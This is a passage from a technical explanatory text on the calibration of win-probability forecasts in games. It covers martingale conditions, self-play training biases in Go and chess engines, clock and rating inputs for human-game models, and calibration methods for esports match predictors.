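Too much movement is a sign of a faulty forecast. Foster and Stine tested this on 4,622 professional basketball games with the score recorded every 15 seconds. Their simplest model used only the score difference and the home team, so a five-point lead counted as much in the first quarter as with ten seconds left. Its forecasts moved far more than they should have. A model that included the time remaining did better, but its forecasts still moved too much. After they were corrected further, the average total movement in the test season was statistically indistinguishable from the target of 0.25. *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time* (2021) treats too little movement as a fault as well.

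Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, call a sequence of forecasts calibrated if each forecast is correct given all the forecasts before it. They prove that this holds exactly when the forecasts, followed by the actual result, form a martingale. In one of their examples, a forecaster who dislikes large revisions always moves only halfway to the best estimate. If the evidence raises the best estimate of Black's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, this forecaster says 65%, and anyone who knows the habit can expect a further rise.

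Forecasts that are calibrated separately at each move can fail this test. Suppose an engine gives Ben's numbers at move 50 and Anna's constant 50% at move 60. Both sets are calibrated, but anyone who saw 80% at move 50 knows the number will drop by 30 points, and can forecast the result better than the engine at move 60.

The expectation in the formula covers the moves the players actually make. When a strong engine analyzes an amateur game, its value for the player who just moved tends to fall, because amateurs often miss the best move. Those drops are predictable, so the values aren't a martingale for amateur games, even if they would be one for games between two copies of the engine.

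### Calibration against the next step

Reinforcement learning, the field that AlphaZero's training method comes from, often trains a value on the next value instead of the final result. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define calibration in the same way. Let v(S) be the value of a state S, R the reward received on the next step, S′ the state that follows and γ a discount factor slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value is Bellman calibrated if

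E[R + γ v(S′) | v(S)] = v(S)

In Go, the only reward comes at the end and there is normally no discount. The condition then means that among positions rated 70%, the average value after the next move is also 70%. If that move ends the game, the actual result replaces the value. A tester can check this from single moves without waiting for games to finish.

van der Laan and Kallus describe the condition as necessary but weak. True values always satisfy it, but inaccurate values can too, because errors in different states may cancel within a group. In a long game, even a large error can be nearly invisible. Take an engine that shows 70% for Black at all 60 positions of every game, although Black wins only half the games. At the first 59 positions the next value is 70%, just as the condition requires. Only at the last one does the target become the result, which averages 50%. The average target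 is (59 × 70% + 50%)/60 = 69.7%. The engine misses the next step by 0.3 points on average and the result by 20.

Their bound on the error of a value multiplies the Bellman calibration error by at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The bound also includes a refinement error, which is the error that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the original number. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, their correction reduced the calibration error to about 77% of its original size. The average squared error against the next step hardly changed, so the correction improved the scale of the values but added no new information about individual states.

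Francis-Meretzki and colleagues study how to forecast, at every step, whether a robot will succeed at a task such as picking up an object. They use a Brier score to compare each step's forecast with the eventual outcome, and they prove that the forecast with the lowest expected score is the value function, the average total reward given everything seen so far. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the probability of success. The theorem extends the average-result argument for the value head to a sequence of forecasts. It applies to the policy that generates the attempts, and it describes the best possible function, which a trained network may not reach.

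The connection makes it possible to train the network with an existing method called temporal-difference learning. At every step but the last, the loss is the squared difference between the network's current forecast and its next one. At the last step, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

One of the datasets has 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks with a real robot arm, so a constant forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. On tasks left out of training, a network trained on final outcomes scored 0.288, worse than the constant, while the same type of network scored 0.215 with temporal-difference training. But for one combination of robot model and simulated tasks, temporal-difference training worsened the score on new tasks from 0.148 to 0.163. Brier scores also depend on how well forecasts discriminate between attempts, so the improvements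 may not come from better calibration alone.

### A consistent model with the wrong probabilities

A model can satisfy the martingale condition exactly under its own assumptions and still be miscalibrated. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) demonstrates this with Twenty20 cricket. Each team bats for up to 120 balls, and the team batting second tries to pass the other's total before it runs out of balls or loses ten wickets (a wicket is lost when a batter is out). The state of the chase consists of the balls remaining, wickets in hand and runs required.

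Mishra estimates from past matches how likely each outcome of the next ball is, from no runs to six, or a wicket. The chance of winning then follows by working backwards from the end of the chase, much as a program finds the game-theoretic value of a position, except that it averages over outcomes instead of choosing the best move:

V(s) = Σ p(o | s) · V(s_o), summed over outcomes o

Here s_o is the state after outcome o. The formula is the martingale condition. The data cover 1,162 chases in the Indian Premier League from 2008 to 2026. Mishra fitted the models to 998 of them and kept the 164 from the last three seasons for testing.

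The table compares the model's forecasts with results in the seasons used to fit it. This version of the model gives more weight to recent seasons. The required rate is the number of runs needed per six balls.

| Required rate | Average forecast of a win | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| 6–8 | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| 8–10 | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| 10–12 | 18.3% | 29.4% |
| 12–14 | 8.0% | 16.5% |

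Teams given an 18% chance of winning a chase won 29% of the time. The forecasts were too extreme, with probabilities too high for easy chases and too low for hard ones.

On the later seasons, Mishra compared the exact model, without the extra weighting, to boosted decision trees that learned the chance of winning directly from the same three numbers. The exact model had an ECE of 0.163 and the trees 0.077. Teams scored much faster in the later seasons (1.60 runs per ball, up from 1.34), which hurt the exact model. Weighting it towards recent seasons lowered its ECE to 0.131, still higher than that of the trees, which faced the same change without any such adjustment. A constant forecast of the average win rate had the lowest ECE in the comparison, 0.017, but its Brier score of 0.250 was worse than the exact model's 0.164.

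Mishra attributes the error to the assumption that each ball is independent of earlier ones once the three numbers are known. The estimated probabilities for single balls closely matched the actual frequencies at every required rate, so they didn't seem to be the problem. But scoring came in streaks of about three to five balls. A streak can turn a hard chase into a win or an easy one into a loss, so real chases were less predictable than the model's. To test this, Mishra simulated chases from runs of 20 consecutive real balls instead of independent ones, and the average gap between forecasts and results shrank by 26%.

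Mishra regards the 26% as a minimum because the simulation breaks every streak that crosses from one run of balls to the next. Streaks have been shown to cause part of the error, but the argument that they cause the rest depends on ruling out other explanations. The check on single balls compared averages at each required rate, so it would have missed errors that cancel out within those averages.

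The forecast is a martingale only under the model's own probabilities for the next ball, but Wilkinson and Ferro's result requires a martingale under the real process. In the matches, the forecast for the chasing team rose by an average of 0.05 percentage points per ball. Over the 1,162 chases, this adds up to 62 wins, or about 5 percentage points per chase. A Go or chess engine's search can have the same weakness, because its values can be consistent within the tree without matching the results of players who choose other moves.

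Adjusting the cricket forecasts to match the results would break the formula that makes them consistent. Suppose the adjustment turns 20% into 30% and 40% into 48% and leaves 0% alone. A chase at 20% that goes to 0% or 40% with equal probability would then start at 30% but average 24% after the next ball, when the two should be equal. Mishra therefore recommends reporting the calibrated number as the chance of winning and using the exact model's number to measure how much each ball and player contributed.

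## Why does training on game results not guarantee calibration?

Training pushes a value head's output towards the average result of its training games. The network can reach that average only if it has many independent results and enough capacity to give different positions different values. The average describes the finished engine only if the games come from that engine, playing as it normally plays. Self-play training does not fully meet any of these conditions. Some of the resulting errors make the output too extreme, and others make it too cautious.

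### One result for a whole game

Every position in a game is labeled with that game's result. Successive Go positions differ by a single stone, so a network that recognizes which game a position comes from can output the result without evaluating the position.

Suppose Black wins 70% of games from a certain type of position. With results counted as 1 and 0, a network that always outputs 70% has an average squared error of 0.21. A network that has memorized the training games has zero error on them, but on a new game it might output the result of the most similar training game. It then gives Black 100% in seven positions out of ten and 0% in the other three, although Black wins 70% of the games in both groups. Its average squared error on new games is 0.42, twice that of the first network.

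DeepMind ran into this problem with the original AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues first trained its value network on games between strong amateurs on the KGS server. The data set had 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 games, or about 184 positions per result. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on held-out ones, and they concluded that the network had memorized results. (They used labels of +1 and −1, so these errors aren't Brier scores.)

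They then built a new data set of 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game:

1. The program picked a random move number U between 1 and 450.
2. A policy network trained on human games played the first U − 1 moves.
3. The program played one legal move completely at random.
4. A stronger policy network, improved through self-play, played both sides for the rest of the game.
5. The program stored only the position just after the random move, together with the final result.

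On this data the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on held-out positions, so memorization had nearly disappeared. The random move added variety but came before the stored position, so the label was still an unbiased sample of the stronger policy network's results against itself. That network played without search, so the value didn't describe games played by the full AlphaGo.

AlphaGo Zero went back to using every position. In its three-day run, Silver and colleagues made 700,000 training updates with 2,048 positions each, about 1.4 billion in total, from 4.9 million games. Training therefore used each result about 290 times on average, compared with about 53 times for the original value network. But AlphaGo Zero kept replacing old games with new ones, and its value head shared most of its layers with the policy head. Silver and colleagues found that merging the two networks reduced the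 value error, which they attribute partly to the shared layers having to serve both purposes. When they trained the same design on a fixed set of human games, they cut the weight of the value loss to 0.01 to avoid overfitting.

A shortage of games can still cause overfitting in self-play. Wu tested a version of KataGo that ran 600 simulations on every move and so produced fewer games for the same computation. An informal test showed "major overfitting due to lack of data", and Wu doubled the number of recent positions used for training. He suspected even this didn't fully solve the problem.

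Wu also trained KataGo to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. These labels give more detail than the game result, which doesn't show where the mistake was if Black loses because the network misjudged one corner. Without these extra outputs, a shorter run needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. This comparison measured strength, not calibration, but it fits the view that game results alone contain too little information.

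### A game with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true winning chances in Go, so it is hard to measure how much the shared labels harm the estimates. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) avoids this problem by using a simplified version of American football whose true win probabilities can be computed. The field has lines numbered 0 to 4, and the ball starts on line 2. On each play it moves one line left or right with equal probability. Reaching line 0 scores a point for the first team, and reaching line 4 scores a point for the second. After each score, the ball returns to line 2. The team ahead after 56 plays wins, and a coin flip decides a tie.

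We can calculate the true winning chances by working backwards from the end of the game. With one play left, the score tied and the ball on line 1, the first team has a 50% chance of scoring and winning. If it doesn't score, the coin flip decides the game, so its overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

Brill and colleagues simulated 4,101 games with 229,656 plays in total, matching the number of games in a 16-year set of real football games. They trained boosted decision trees to predict the winner from the play number, the position of the ball and the score difference. They repeated this 100 times with new data and compared the forecasts with the true probabilities.

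To isolate the effect of shared results, they also trained on data sets with the same number of plays but fewer plays from each game. At one extreme, every play came from its own game. Accuracy fell steadily as more plays shared a result. They then calculated how many plays from separate games would give the same accuracy as the ordinary data:

| Games | Plays in total | Equivalent number of independent plays | Share |
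|---|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 115,000 | 36,000 | 31% |
| 4,101 | 230,000 | 128,000 | 56% |
| 8,202 | 459,000 | 387,000 | 84% |

The loss shrinks as the number of games grows, which is encouraging for Go engines because they train on millions of games. But the simulated game has only a few hundred common situations, while most Go positions past the opening never recur. Brill and colleagues expect the share to be lower even in real football, because it is far more complex than their simulated version.

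With the number of games fixed, the model was much more accurate when trained on all 56 plays from each game than on just one, because the extra plays covered more situations. AlphaGo's solution of training on one position per game worked because DeepMind generated 30 million new games. Keeping one position from each of the human games would have left only 160,000.

Brill and colleagues also tested whether an analyst could measure the forecasts' uncertainty with the bootstrap, which creates new data sets by sampling from the original at random, with replacement, and refits the model to each. The spread of the 101 resulting forecasts gives an interval that should contain the true probability 90% of the time.

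| What the bootstrap draws | Intervals containing the true probability | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 points |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 points |
| Games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 points |
| The same, with only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 points |

The usual method treats plays as independent, and its intervals were much too narrow. To make the intervals contain the true probability 90% of the time, Brill and colleagues had to widen them to an average width of 6.3 percentage points. Even then, the intervals contained the true probability only about 85% of the time when it was near 30% or 70%. They could find the right width only because they knew the true probabilities, which an analyst of real games doesn't know.

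The 6.3-point figure doesn't carry over to Go engines, which use a different kind of model and far more games. It also doesn't measure miscalibration, because errors in different situations can cancel. But some of the errors were systematic. They were largest early in the game, especially for big leads, which are rare at that stage. A model could therefore be well calibrated overall and still misjudge early leads.

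### Games by earlier versions

The original AlphaGo's value network learned from a fixed policy network. In AlphaGo Zero, the player improved while the value head was learning to predict its results, so the training data included games by earlier versions of the player. Silver and colleagues drew the training positions from the latest 500,000 games, about a tenth of the three-day run, or roughly seven hours of play at an even pace. A new network took over self-play only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, which added a further delay. KataGo's training window grew from 250,000 positions to about 22 million, or 9% of all the positions in its main run.

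The delay tends to make the output too close to 50% if stronger players are better at holding a lead. In the bell-curve model, suppose mistakes typically shift the score by 6 points for the oldest version in the window and by 5 for the newest. Black's chance of winning with a 5-point lead then rises from 80% to 84%. A network trained on the whole window would output about 82%, which is 2 percentage points too low for the newest version. A shorter window would reduce this error but would also contain fewer independent results.

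Another way to get more up-to-date labels is to train on the search value instead of the result. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) describes this method and compares it with training one network to imitate another. Each position then has its own label instead of sharing one with the rest of the game. But the search value is built from the network's own outputs. If the network overrates a type of position by 10 points and the search does too, training on the search value preserves the error. An equal mix of search value and result would put the target 5 points too high, so the error would shrink with repeated training.

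Networks can also get worse at evaluating some positions as training goes on. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained small AlphaZero networks of different sizes on four board games. One was Oware, in which players capture pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same positions. The largest Oware network's value error on early positions fell, leveled off and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling.

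Neumann and Gros hypothesize that changing labels may be responsible. A late position is decided, so its label stays nearly the same throughout training, but the results from an early position change as the players improve. The network may have fitted the stable late positions at the expense of the early ones. The value error doesn't show how much of the damage was to calibration.

The smaller networks predicted early positions better than the large ones did, but their error jumped by up to a factor of ten where late positions began to dominate the data. This fits the idea that a small network lacks the capacity to represent both kinds of position well.

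### Random moves and deliberate blunders

A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a self-play engine chooses its moves. At temperature T, the engine plays each move with a probability proportional to its number of visits raised to the power 1/T. For a search that gave three moves 600, 150 and 50 visits, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | First move | Second move | Third move |
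|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the third move is a blunder, an engine at temperature 1 will still play it about once in 16 games from this position. The result of that game then becomes the label for every earlier position too, although the finished engine would hardly ever make that mistake in a match.

The effect is clearest in drawn endgames where only one side is in danger. If random moves cause the defender to lose 20% of the training games from an ending that the finished engine always draws, the other side's average score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, when it should be 50%. In winning positions, random moves make the average too low. If the engine would win 95% of games but a random blunder turns one win in ten into a loss, the average falls to 85.5%.

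Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) reports that Leela had the problem with drawn positions, rating them too highly and waiting for its opponent to blunder. The developers had followed AlphaZero's published description, which had random move choices throughout the game. DeepMind later released more details, including pseudocode that limited the randomness to the first 15 moves by each side. Leela's developers added a setting that ends the randomness after a chosen move, and another that restricts it to moves rated close to the best one. They thought training with the 15-move limit might improve Leela's endgames.

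A longer random phase makes serious blunders much more likely. If each random choice has a 1% chance of being a serious blunder, 26% of games will contain at least one when the random phase lasts 30 turns, counting both players, and 70% will when it lasts 120. An early cutoff also leaves later positions with clean labels, since no random moves follow them.

The problem remains for opening positions. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes training another type of chess network on Leela's games. Relying less on the first 50 turns of each game seemed to help, because the games contained several random blunders, but the developers didn't test this exhaustively. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) had already announced more ways to reduce the temperature gradually during a game.

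The developers also began to correct the labels after games ended. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* mentions a "deblunder" function that corrects for deliberate blunders when the project processes its training data. The developers list it, along with their temperature adjustments, among the changes meant to make the win, draw and loss probabilities more realistic, but they give no figures for how much either one helped.

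Suppose White has an expected score of 60%, blunders because of a random choice and loses. The loss is a fair label for positions after the blunder, but it is misleading for those before it. Leela's data processing can identify the blunder by comparing the evaluations of the best move and the move played. It could then label the earlier positions 60% instead of 0%. As with training on search values, any error in the 60% becomes part of the label.

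KataGo avoids some of the problem during play. On the three-quarters of turns with a quick search, Wu turned off the random noise and other settings that encourage exploration, so the engine would play as strongly as possible. It still explores on the remaining turns, which provide the training positions.

Resignation also distorts the labels. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked clearly lost. Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10% of games and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games could have been won. In the other 90%, a resignation counts as a loss even if the engine would have recovered. If the true chance of winning at the point of resignation is 5%, wins make up 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of the labels. This makes the output slightly too extreme in nearly decided positions, whereas random blunders usually make it too cautious there.

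### Squared error and cross-entropy near certainty

Squared error and cross-entropy have the same target, but they differ in how much they penalize a network for missing it. The table shows how much the average loss rises when a forecast is 2 percentage points off, with results counted as 1 and 0:

| True chance | Forecast | Extra squared error | Extra cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
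| 97% | 95% | 0.0004 | 0.0049 |
| 97% | 99% | 0.0004 | 0.0132 |

Squared error adds the same expected penalty for forecasting 99% when the true chance of winning is 97% as for forecasting 52% when it is 50%. Cross-entropy adds about 16 times as much for the first error as for the second. Training with squared error therefore rewards a network little for distinguishing a nearly certain win from a 97% chance of winning.

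Squared error is also slower than cross-entropy to correct an output that is wrongly close to 0% or 100%. The original AlphaGo's value network, trained with squared error, computed its output as v = tanh(a), which maps an internal number a to the range from −1 to +1. Training adjusts a in proportion to 2(z − v)(1 − v²), where z is the result. After a loss (z = −1), the size of this adjustment is 2 if the network had rated the position as even, but only 0.16 if it had rated the position at 99% (v = 0.98). KataGo's cross-entropy loss has no (1 − v²) factor. Its adjustment is the difference between the forecast and the result, which grows from 0.5 to 0.99 in the same two cases.

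On the GitHub page for his earlier Go experiments, Wu, writing as lightvector, compared squared error with cross-entropy for predicting human moves. Squared error raised the share of correct first guesses by about 0.2 percentage points but lowered the share of moves found among the top four guesses by about the same amount. Wu explains that cross-entropy penalizes the network more for giving surprising moves too small a probability. These comparisons were informal and concerned the policy output. The same reasoning would apply to surprising game results, but Wu didn't test that here.

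Training with cross-entropy can still produce overconfidence if the network can memorize games. Once it has memorized a game that Black won, raising its forecast of a Black win from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that game from 0.105 to 0.010. The loss keeps falling until the forecast reaches 100%, even though the outcomes of similar positions in new games remain uncertain. The penalty on large weights and a steady supply of new games both limit this overconfidence.

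Memorization and resignation make a value head's output more extreme, while older games and random blunders tend to pull it towards 50%. The balance depends on the engine, so there is no general reason to expect value heads to be overconfident. Even ELF's estimate of 95% after a small opening error would be overconfident only if ELF won clearly less than 95% of such games against itself.

### Is it still calibrated for its own self-play?

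Despite these problems, a value head could still be close to calibrated for the kind of games it trains on, because errors on individual positions can cancel. Training also corrects some systematic errors directly. In KataGo, the last layer before the forecast includes an adjustable constant, and raising it makes every position look better for the player to move. With q for the forecast and y for the result, the cross-entropy stops falling with respect to this constant when

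Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

This means that the average forecast equals the average result. Let aᵢ be the number behind each forecast on the log-odds scale, where zero stands for 50%. Stretching or shrinking all these numbers by the same factor also can't reduce the loss any further once

Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ) aᵢ = 0

If the forecasts were all too extreme, this sum would be positive, and training would shrink them. The small penalty on large weights changes these conditions slightly. A fully trained network therefore can't be overconfident in all its forecasts for its training games. It can still be miscalibrated in particular probability ranges or stages of the game if those errors cancel, and the argument doesn't cover new games if the network has memorized its training games.

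The small gap between AlphaGo's errors on training and held-out positions suggests that a value network can largely avoid memorization when it has enough games, but it doesn't show that the network is calibrated. The errors would also be similar if the network were equally miscalibrated on both sets. AlphaGo Zero's resignation test compares estimates with results more directly, though only for games that looked lost. It is weak evidence of calibration because the program adjusts the threshold to keep mistaken resignations below 5%. If the value head gave 15% to positions that the engine wins only 4% of the time, the program could resign at 15% and still meet that limit.

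The average error of 6 percentage points in the Pokémon project PokaiTrainer is more informative because it comes from a network's own self-play. A network that had fully minimized its loss on results from the same kind of games would have an average error close to zero. Either training hadn't reached that minimum, or it used different games or labels from the test.

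## What does the position leave out?

A value head's input is the current board position, sometimes with the last few positions added. In games between people, the result also depends on factors the board doesn't show, such as how much time each player has left and how strong the players are. A network that doesn't receive this information can at best output the average result across these conditions. That average can be perfectly calibrated over all games and still be wrong for every group when the games are grouped by time remaining.

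### One number for two groups

Suppose that in a certain chess position, the player to move wins 70% of games with ample time on the clock and 40% in time trouble. Ignore draws. A network that sees only the board must give the same output in both cases, and training pushes that output towards the share of wins in the pooled games. The share depends on how many of the players were short of time:

| Players in time trouble | Pooled estimate | Error with ample time | Error in time trouble |
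|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 6 points too low | 24 points too high |
| 50% | 55% | 15 points too low | 15 points too high |
| 80% | 46% | 24 points too low | 6 points too high |

If the games are split evenly between the two groups, the network's 55% is calibrated for the pooled games, even though one group wins 70% of the time and the other 40%. More training games or a larger network wouldn't help tell the groups apart, because their inputs are identical. Each group's win rate differs from the prediction by 0.15, so the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225.

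Calibration of this kind also depends on the mix of players staying the same. If 20% of the players in the training games were in time trouble, the network outputs 64%. In faster games where 80% are in time trouble, players win only 46% of the time, even though the chances within each group are unchanged, so the forecast is 18 points too high.

The position leaves out much less in self-play games. The engine plays both sides, with no clock and usually the same search settings for each, so the players don't differ in rating or time. The training data does mix games by older and newer versions of the network, which the input doesn't identify. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network design on both self-play and human games. A network with 4 million parameters picked the correct result, out of win, draw and loss, for 89.0% of positions from Leela Chess Zero's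 self-play. A network with 5 million parameters did so for 62.8% of positions from human games, even though it also received both players' ratings. The comparison is rough, because accuracy also depends on how common each result is and on which positions the test includes. Still, lower accuracy on human games is what one would expect if human results depend more on things outside the position.

### A chess network with and without the clock

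Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured what the clock adds. They trained two networks of about 23 million parameters on the same human games from the website Lichess, for one million steps each. Both use the Chessformer design, which receives the current position, the seven before it and both ratings, and both have a WDL output. One network also receives:

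- the time control, meaning the starting time and the seconds added per move
- the time each player has left
- the recent tempo, a summary of how long the last eight moves took, counting both sides

The other network has the same inputs for time, but they always contain zeros.

The training games date from 2023 through 2025. The test used 1,500,029 positions from games played in May 2026 by players rated 1200 to 2500. About half came from blitz games, which typically give each player a few minutes, 38% from even faster bullet games and 13% from slower rapid games.

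| Measure | With the clock | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result (win, draw or loss) | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| Correct move | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Correct move with under 5% of the starting time left | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Average error in predicted thinking time | 2.33 s | 3.45 s |

Including the clock improved the prediction of results by 4.1 percentage points and the prediction of moves by only 0.7. Dziwniel and Lu attribute much of the gain in results to games in which both players are short of time. A player who runs out of time normally loses, however good the position is.

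Time trouble also makes people play worse. Dziwniel and Lu used Stockfish to measure how far moves fell short of the best one. The average loss was 60 centipawns when players had more than half their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%.

The position gives some information about the clock, because some types of position are more common in time trouble. To separate the effect of the clock from that of the position, Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock inputs and kept the positions fixed. In real positions with less than 5% of the time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with clock inputs blundered on 11.4%, and on 9.0% when it received a comfortable clock and tempo for the same positions. The network without clock inputs blundered on 9.5%. The clock inputs therefore affect the predicted moves directly. Dziwniel and Lu don't report the same test for the WDL output, so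 it is less clear how much of the 4.1 points comes from the clock race itself.

The result comparison also rests on a single training run for each network. Dziwniel and Lu repeated shorter runs three times, but report only those runs' move predictions. Positions from one game share a result, so 1.5 million positions contain far fewer independent results. For both reasons, 4.1 is approximate, though a gap that large is unlikely to be only noise.

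None of these figures measures calibration. Outcome accuracy is how often the result the network rated most probable happened, whatever probability the network gave it. In the example with an even split, a forecaster who always says 55% picks the player to move every time and is right in 55% of games. A forecaster who sees the clock picks the player to move when that player's chance is 70% and the opponent when it is 40%, and is right in (70% + 60%)/2 = 65% of games. The second forecaster's accuracy is 10 points higher, but both are calibrated. If the second forecaster said 95% instead of 70%, accuracy would still be 65%, but the forecaster would no longer be calibrated.

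Accuracy can also stay the same when useful information is added. Suppose the two groups won 90% and 60% of their games. The player to move would be the favorite in both, so adding the clock wouldn't change any pick, and accuracy would be 75% with or without it. But without the clock, the pooled forecast of 75% would be off by 15 points for each group.

The experiment does support the claim that the clock contains information about the result that the board and ratings don't. Estimates made without the clock are therefore likely to be too high for some groups of players and too low for others. Dziwniel and Lu report no ECE or reliability diagram, so their results don't show how large these errors are or whether either network is calibrated overall.

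### Ratings as an input

A rating gap can matter as much as the time left on the clock. In an equal position, a player rated 200 points higher should score about 75%. A network given only the board would predict 50%. That is correct on average if the stronger player is to move half the time, but it is off by 25 percentage points in every such game.

Maia is a series of networks that predict human moves. The original version, described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), was a set of nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each was trained on 12 million games and had a value output for the player to move. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the set with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. They trained its value head on results of 1, 0 and −1, so the output tends towards an expected score. CSSLab, the University of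 Toronto group that develops the series, warns in its *Maia-2* documentation that the number is "not a calibrated win probability".

Allie, a chess program from 2024, takes both ratings and the time control, but not the time remaining. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, represent a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a 500-rated player and one for a 3000-rated player:

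e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A rating of 1750 is therefore an equal mix, and similar ratings produce similar inputs. Allie was trained on 91 million blitz games, and its value head was trained to minimize the squared error between its prediction and the game's final result.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the estimates from Allie's value head correlated with game results, and compared them with evaluations from Stockfish, which searched a million positions for each one. Allie's correlation was about as high as Stockfish's, and slightly higher at some stages of the game. The researchers suggest this may be because Stockfish doesn't receive the players' ratings. For both programs, the correlation rose as games went on. The result is impressive for a network that learned only from human games, but correlation is weak evidence of calibration.

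Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. Halving every forecast's distance from 50% leaves the correlation unchanged. Take the 100 positions that Ben and Dan rated in the earlier example, half of which Black wins 80% of the time and half 20%, and add a third forecaster, who says 51% and 49%:

| Forecasts for the two groups | Correlation with results | ECE |
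|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (Ben) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% (Dan) | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.6 | 0.29 |

All three forecasters separate the groups equally well, so the correlation is the same, although the last one's probabilities barely favor either side. A number that isn't a probability, such as a centipawn score, can also correlate highly with results.

Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense. Their skill calibration error is the difference between Allie's playing strength and that of its human opponents. In 7,483 online games spread over several versions of Allie and a Maia baseline, the best version had an average error of 49 Elo points. This error doesn't measure whether Allie wins 70% of the positions it rates at 70%.

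Maia-3, the latest version in the series and the human-play model in the Chessformer paper, has a WDL output. Users can set each player's rating separately. CSSLab's documentation, *Maia-3*, describes the three numbers as "human-game outcome predictions" and distinguishes them from evaluations found by search. The program also displays centipawns derived from the WDL output, but only for compatibility with chess software.

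Monroe and colleagues report accuracy and loss for the value head of the smaller Maia-3 networks, but no ECE or reliability diagram. Two of the networks each picked the correct result for 62.6% of positions, but one had a loss of 0.754 and the other 0.739. The second gave better probabilities, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The loss depends on both calibration and sharpness, so it doesn't show which of them improved.

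Maia-3 has no clock input. Its developers also remove all positions after either player first drops below 30 seconds, both in training and in the main test. This removes the positions in which the clock matters most, but the clock still affects the labels of the positions that remain. A position from move 20 counts as a loss if the player runs out of time on move 50. The output therefore averages over how well players of that rating usually manage their time. It describes blitz positions from before either player runs low on time, so applying it to a player with ten seconds left is an extrapolation.

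### Noise in team games

A snapshot of a team video game leaves out even more. In League of Legends, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game, two teams of five players fight to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a character called a champion. *A Confidence-Calibrated MOBA Game Winner Predictor* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2020) presents a network that predicts the winner of a match in progress. Its 295 inputs cover the time elapsed, the champions, the number of kills and the differences in gold and experience, but not where the players are on the map or what they are planning. All the matches in the study were between players in the top 0.01%.

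Kim and colleagues reasoned that some states are noisier than others, so the network should moderate some forecasts more than others. A neural network normally computes a number called a logit for each result and then converts the logits to probabilities. Theirs works as follows:

1. For each result, the network outputs an average logit μ and a spread σ.
2. The program draws several random logits, μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a bell curve.
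3. It converts each draw to probabilities and averages them.
4. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between that average and the actual winner.

Suppose the logits favor blue by 2, which gives blue an 88% chance of winning. If noise moves this lead to 4 or 0 with equal probability, the chances are 98% and 50%, and the average is 74%. Noise of only 1 in each direction gives an average of 84%. The same lead therefore produces a forecast closer to 50% when the state is noisier. Temperature scaling, the standard correction they compared it with, divides all logits by one constant, so it gives the same forecast for any two states with the same logits.

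| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.95% | 4.47% | 0.515 |
| Temperature scaling | 72.95% | 1.11% | 0.505 |
| Input-dependent noise | 73.81% | 0.57% | 0.515 |

The noise model has the lowest ECE, but its log loss is no better than the uncorrected network's and worse than with temperature scaling. By that measure its probabilities are less useful, perhaps because it makes some confident mistakes that raise log loss but cancel out within the ECE bins. The gap between ECEs of 0.57% and 1.11% is also small for a test on 10,000 matches. With one position per match, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.8% by chance. Kim and colleagues had data from every minute, which lowers that figure, but by less than independent positions would, because positions from the same match share a result.

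It is also doubtful that σ measures the real noise. The loss depends only on the averaged probability, and a lead of 1.05 with no noise gives the same 74% as a lead of 2 with noise of 2. The match result can't distinguish these two cases, just as it can't distinguish open positions from settled capturing races. The method may still help the network learn more moderate probabilities, but it can't replace the missing facts.

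Later work suggests that good calibration in League of Legends doesn't require a noise model. Choi, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data*, used logistic regression, a much simpler method, with only 14 inputs. They trained it separately on the state of the game after 5, 10 and 15 minutes, with 40,000 test matches each time:

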